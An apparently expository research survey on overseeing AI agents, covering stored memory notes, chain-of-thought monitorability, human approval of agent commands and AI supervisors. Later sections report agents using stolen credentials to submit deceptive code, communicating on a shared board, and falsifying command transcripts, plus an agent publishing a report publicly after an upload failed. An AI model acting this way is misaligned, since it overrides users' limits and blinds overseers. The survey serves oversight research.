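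The researchers tested the effect of stored rules with three open models in three simulated environments, which involved household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After each of ten rounds of training tasks, the agents attempted a separate set of test tasks. Agents that kept only records of what they had done succeeded 53.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for those that kept only rules and 49.3% for those that kept both. The best design succeeded 59.9% of the time. It kept the records but wrote fresh guidance for each task when needed, then discarded it.

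The researchers tested storage more directly by comparing agents that wrote guidance and discarded it with agents that stored it for later tasks. Agents that discarded it did better in all four comparisons. One model's success rate on household tasks was 54.7% when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For a stronger model, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. Storing guidance seems to do more harm when the agent is less capable, but four comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

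The evidence for error reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that suspect rules were associated with earlier suspect rules, but they counted a rule as suspect if it was associated with poor results, which does not prove that the rule caused those results. Discarding guidance also does not completely break the cycle, because the records still show what the agent did under its influence.

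In these experiments, the agents apply the rules too widely and for too long. A private code would not explain this, because the rules are in plain English and the agents follow them in roughly their ordinary sense. A reviewer who reads only the rule cannot tell when it will stop being true or which tasks the agent will treat as similar.

### Whether a word has the same effect everywhere

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026), Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu tested more directly whether a model's own words have the expected effect when it reads them back. They trained two small language models to insert markers into their reasoning. One marker introduces the model's current best answer, another means that it will continue reasoning, and a third that it will stop.

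At 200 points for each model, the researchers replaced a "continue" marker with a "stop" marker, or the reverse, and let the model carry on. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen3-8B, did what the new marker called for:

| Task | "Continue" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 30.9% | 100.0% |
| Preparing a meal in a simulated kitchen | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| Avoiding hazards on a grid | 97.0% | 100.0% |

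The marker's effect depended on the task. In mathematics, the model usually finished quickly once it had a confident answer, even if the text included an instruction to continue. In the kitchen task, the model had learned to associate stopping with certain actions and lengths of reasoning, so a "stop" marker near the beginning had almost no effect.

These markers are artificial, and ordinary words may have more stable effects because models have seen them in so many contexts. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will respond to a note in one setting as it did when tested in another. In the one-bit example, the probability $p$ that the controller copies what it reads can vary with the task.

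### What readability costs

Designers will accept readable memory more easily if it does not make their systems worse. The earlier case of DeepSeek-R1, where a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, suggests that it might make them slightly worse. Cui and colleagues found no such drop. After training with the markers, Qwen3-8B solved 69.2% of the mathematics problems instead of 62.5% and improved slightly on the other two tasks. A second model matched or exceeded its original performance on all three.

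The markers were also useful for oversight. On the hazard task, a simple program checked each action marked in the reasoning as the current best answer. If the final choice was unsafe, the program substituted the latest safe one, which raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. In this experiment, though, the model only had to write down answers it already had. Requiring readable text could reduce performance much more if the model had to put into words a computation that it does better without them.

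Shorter reasoning saves money because developers pay for every token, but OpenAI's results suggest that it can also remove evidence a monitor needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports that training for shorter reasoning does not always make it less faithful or harder to monitor, so the effect probably depends on what the training removes. Reviewers would lose little if the model stopped rechecking the same sum, but they could lose all the evidence they need if it left out the sentence that explains a decision.

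Requiring words at all is potentially a larger drawback, because writing discards most of the detail in the network's activations. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the activation that produced it may consist of thousands of numbers. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a design that avoids this loss by feeding the network's last activation straight back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut and a design from 2025 as examples of models that might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

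Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, reports that OpenAI has since used a related method, *recurrent depth*, in part of Astra, a leading commercial model. A network with recurrent depth passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes a word. For example, a 60-layer network that runs a block of 20 layers four times instead of once performs 120 layers of computation between one word and the next. A calculation that used to require a written intermediate result may now be completed before the next word is written.

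According to Kahn, studies have found that such networks can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Showing less reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. Developers therefore have two commercial reasons to reduce the text, even if they would like to keep it readable.

Several safety researchers criticised OpenAI's decision. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Others worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the method further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. He and his colleagues said they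 had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible.

The published evidence does not settle this dispute. OpenAI is "quite confident" that its architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over the form of its reasoning, and found that this control increased during reinforcement learning. But that statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which extra computation between words would be expected to improve. The two abilities rose together and may have one cause or several. Nobody outside the company can tell which without a comparable model that lacks the new design.

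### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could test the meaning of stored notes by changing them, much as Anthropic paraphrased its translator's descriptions to look for hidden codes. Korbak and colleagues proposed a similar test for chains of thought, in which researchers alter the text and see whether the final output changes. For the note about Monday's tests, the researcher would first delete it and confirm that the agent behaves differently, since an agent that ignores a note would pass some of the other tests by default. The edits would then distinguish between ordinary English and a private code:

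| Change to the note | Agent reads ordinary English | Agent reads a private code |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact in different words | Behaves as before | May behave differently |
| "Mondays" becomes "Tuesdays" | Expects failures on Tuesdays | May do something unrelated |
| A person writes the same fact from scratch | Uses the note as before | May get no benefit from it |

The agent should pass these tests in several kinds of task, because the effect of a marker varied so much in the experiment by Cui and colleagues.

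A second measurement would test how well reviewers predict what the agent does next. One group would see a note and the situation in which the agent will read it, and another would see only the situation. The difference in accuracy would show how much the note helps. This comparison would avoid the problem in Li and colleagues' second experiment, where the monitor might have succeeded without the text. If the note raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, about 290 predictions from each group would usually be enough to detect the improvement. A third group would have to predict from the note alone, as real reviewers do, because the later situation has not yet occurred when the agent writes the note.

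*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a less demanding check that developers could run more often. A language model rates whether a person could follow a chain of thought (*legibility*) and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (*coverage*). Neither rating shows that the model being tested used the text, but a fall in either would be a reason to run a more demanding test.

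Researchers would need to repeat all of these measurements as training proceeds. The most informative case would be an agent like MemAgent, in which one model both writes and reads the notes and training rewards only the final answer. If its notes passed the editing and prediction tests at the start but failed them after long training, reviewers would know that plain-language notes can lose their ordinary meaning when nothing preserves it. Running the same tests on two models that perform equally well and differ only in recurrent depth would show how much of any loss comes from reasoning in activations.

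## Whether people can judge an action they are able to read

Even if an agent's words keep their ordinary meaning, a person still has to judge what it proposes to do. Shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system carries out, are a favourable case for reviewers because the operating system fixes their meaning. A reviewer who knows the language can work out exactly what each command will do. Coding agents ask people to approve such commands many times a day, so there is now a good deal of data on how people review single actions.

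A reviewer might approve a harmful action for three reasons. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder called "old":

- *Inattention.* The command also deletes a folder called "new", and the reviewer approves it without reading that far.
- *Missing context.* The command deletes only "old", but the folder holds a colleague's only copy of a report. The reviewer reads carefully and still can't tell, although the colleague could have told them.
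- *Unforeseeable consequences.* The folder is worthless today, but two months later a customer's unexpected request makes it valuable.

A slower pace might cure inattention, and more information might supply missing context. Neither would help with consequences that nobody could foresee.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions and decides whether to allow them instead of asking the user.

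Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to measure how often people miss them.

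It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor, for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands:

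| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so the two checks together would have caught only 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier alone still misses 11%.

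Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the experiment's design favors the classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous, which a classifier should find easiest to catch. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a bad command ran. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands.

The classifier has done worse on harder cases. Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because some file edits bypass the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

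The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

These objections cast more doubt on the comparison between people and the classifier than on the result for people. The result for people doesn't depend on how good the classifier is: 910 of 1,053 testers approved a command whose danger was plain from its text.

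### How much of the failure is fatigue

The tester experiment largely rules out unforeseeable consequences, since the danger was visible in the command. It also rules out most kinds of missing context, although some testers may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The others either did not read the command, did not understand it, or did not care. The published figures cannot separate these explanations, but recording how long each tester spent on the prompt and asking them afterwards what the command did would help.

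Fatigue probably contributed. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. However, people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Some of the decline may reflect differences between the people tested early in a session and those tested later.

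Even if the decline is real, it explains few of the misses. If every tester had performed at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed the other 874. Testers missed most of the commands from the start, perhaps because they had learned to click through such prompts long before the study.

Users' settings are further evidence of this. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

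Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage also builds up over much longer periods. They draw on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when something goes wrong. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, and much of the evidence it cites on AI agents is early or self-reported.

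They also describe a feedback loop in approval training. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent learns to produce work that is easy to skim. The training signal could also become weak. If reviewers approve 97% of harmless steps and 86% of dangerous ones, and each approval earns a reward of 1, then a dangerous step earns roughly 0.11 less on average than a harmless one. With a perfect reviewer, the difference would be 1.

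### Reviewers who knew what they had asked for

People did much better in a study with fewer prompts and plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions over a scripted day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The user's instructions required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked.

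One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. If they had been clicking without reading, the two rates would have been about the same. They spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

The errors were also unevenly spread across the actions. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the others, which included buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. Many people probably thought the call was a good idea. Yan counts their approvals as failures because nobody had asked for the call, but a reviewer who reads a proposal, understands it and likes it has not failed in any of the three ways above.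 Excluding the call, the group blocked about 68% of unrequested actions.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Yan's participants had at most 18 decisions to make, and each prompt stated the data, recipient or amount in ordinary language. They also knew what the assistant was supposed to do, so they had the context they needed. They too worked through a simulation with nothing real at stake, which makes it less likely that low stakes alone explain the 13.6%.

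### What the record of an agent's steps leaves out

Careful readers can still miss errors that are not shown to them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. The agent displayed every step, with summaries and screenshots, and participants could edit its plan or take over. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

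In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetiser section. A list of the agent's steps does not show the steps it missed, so a reviewer has to know the site or think to check it to notice the omission. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further study with 12 people, it helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The rise in misplaced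 confidence suggests that a display should not be judged by how well-informed its users feel.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes people checking finished runs. Some of the errors were visible in the sequence of steps. In one run, though, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real location in Europe. The steps were little help there, because a reviewer had to doubt the place name itself to catch the error.

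AI reviewers have the same trouble. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a set of proposed code changes tidied, but has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The command was readable but did not show whose job it was.

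### Deciding before the outcome is known

A study can isolate the effect of unforeseeable consequences by having the same supervisor judge the same run twice, once during the run and once after the result is known. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) made this comparison with AI models as the supervisors and no human reviewers.

Their agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor received the record so far and the proposed action. It could let the action go ahead or replace it with another, but it could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end. After an intervention, Canale and Soulis let the agent finish the task five times from that point. They also let it finish five times with its original action, and credited the supervisor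 with the difference in success. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success:

| AI supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
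| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone, yet their interventions raised the success rate by less than half. They found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to choose an action that would fix it. Policy dependence is part of the reason, since a correction works only if the agent then behaves sensibly. GPT-6.1 Sol usually made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action, so the agent could still make the same mistake.

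Four of these models also reviewed the 62 failed runs afterwards, with the complete record of each run and the knowledge that it had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections then raised success by 45.2 points, about 15 more than when it supervised live. Hindsight made no detectable difference to how well the other three corrected the failures.

That is to be expected in a simulated office where the agent can open the documents that contain the relevant rules and each task ends after a few dozen steps. The effects of a note that an agent might use in three months are much harder to predict. The estimates also have margins of error of about ten points either way, and all the agents under supervision were small models.

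Thirteen models tried to repair the failed runs afterwards, but there were five runs that none of them could repair. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single correction cannot fix.

### Plans, standing rules and single steps

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That seems plausible, because users can compare the purpose given in a plan with what they wanted, whereas a command in a permission prompt is one of dozens and often appears without the agent's reason for running it.

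But a rejection rate does not show how many faults people catch. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and plans may contain more to object to. The experiment planted dangerous commands but no faulty plans, so the 39% is only weak evidence that people judge plans well, though it is good evidence that they engage with them.

A reviewer who approves a plan also doesn't see what the agent later decides while carrying it out. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer could sensibly have approved the plan to upload the report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan, a risky assumption when something goes wrong partway through.

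Summaries can hide errors as well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements.

Rules set in advance are even more general, and they did not help Yan's participants. Another group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was working. When it asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, they blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with about 60% in the group asked to review every action. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the size of the difference is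 uncertain.

A middle course is to involve people in each decision as the agent makes it. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent that divided its work into separate actions, recorded its decisions in the cells and let the user step in at each one. The researchers report that participants found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. The sample was small, but the result fits the other findings. People seem to review best when each unit is large enough for them to recognise its purpose and small enough for them to see the choice that could go wrong.

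A single memory write is usually smaller than that. A reviewer who sees only "tests in this folder fail on Mondays" is much like someone approving a lone command. They might do better if they saw all the notes from one task, along with a statement of how the agent expects to use them. None of these studies tested reviews of stored notes, so this is a guess.

### How long it takes to read everything

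Even attentive, well-informed reviewers would need time to judge each write. If an agent made a thousand memory writes an hour and each took 30 seconds to review, every hour of its work would require more than eight hours of reviewing. It would still require more than two hours if reviewers took eight seconds per decision, as Yan's participants did.

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what happens with many agents at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate through a shared message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, reading 70,000 items would take

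$$\frac{70{,}000 \times 30}{3{,}600} \approx 583 \text{ hours}$$

Three investigators worked on the case at OpenAI's offices for six days. If each had spent eight hours a day only reading, they would have had about seven seconds per item. Thirty seconds per item is also an optimistic estimate of the time needed, since roughly 6,000 of the items were whole files and METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

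The messages were the smaller part of the material. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. If each were only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

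The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents searched the material, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The investigators tried to check the results by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. METR says its staff had to rely substantially on the agents' judgement.

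Some of that judgement was poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

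The transcripts were not always accurate. In at least 96 of them, agents had tampered with the tool that runs commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Even a careful reader would have been judging a command that never ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, though it could not rule out subtler ones.
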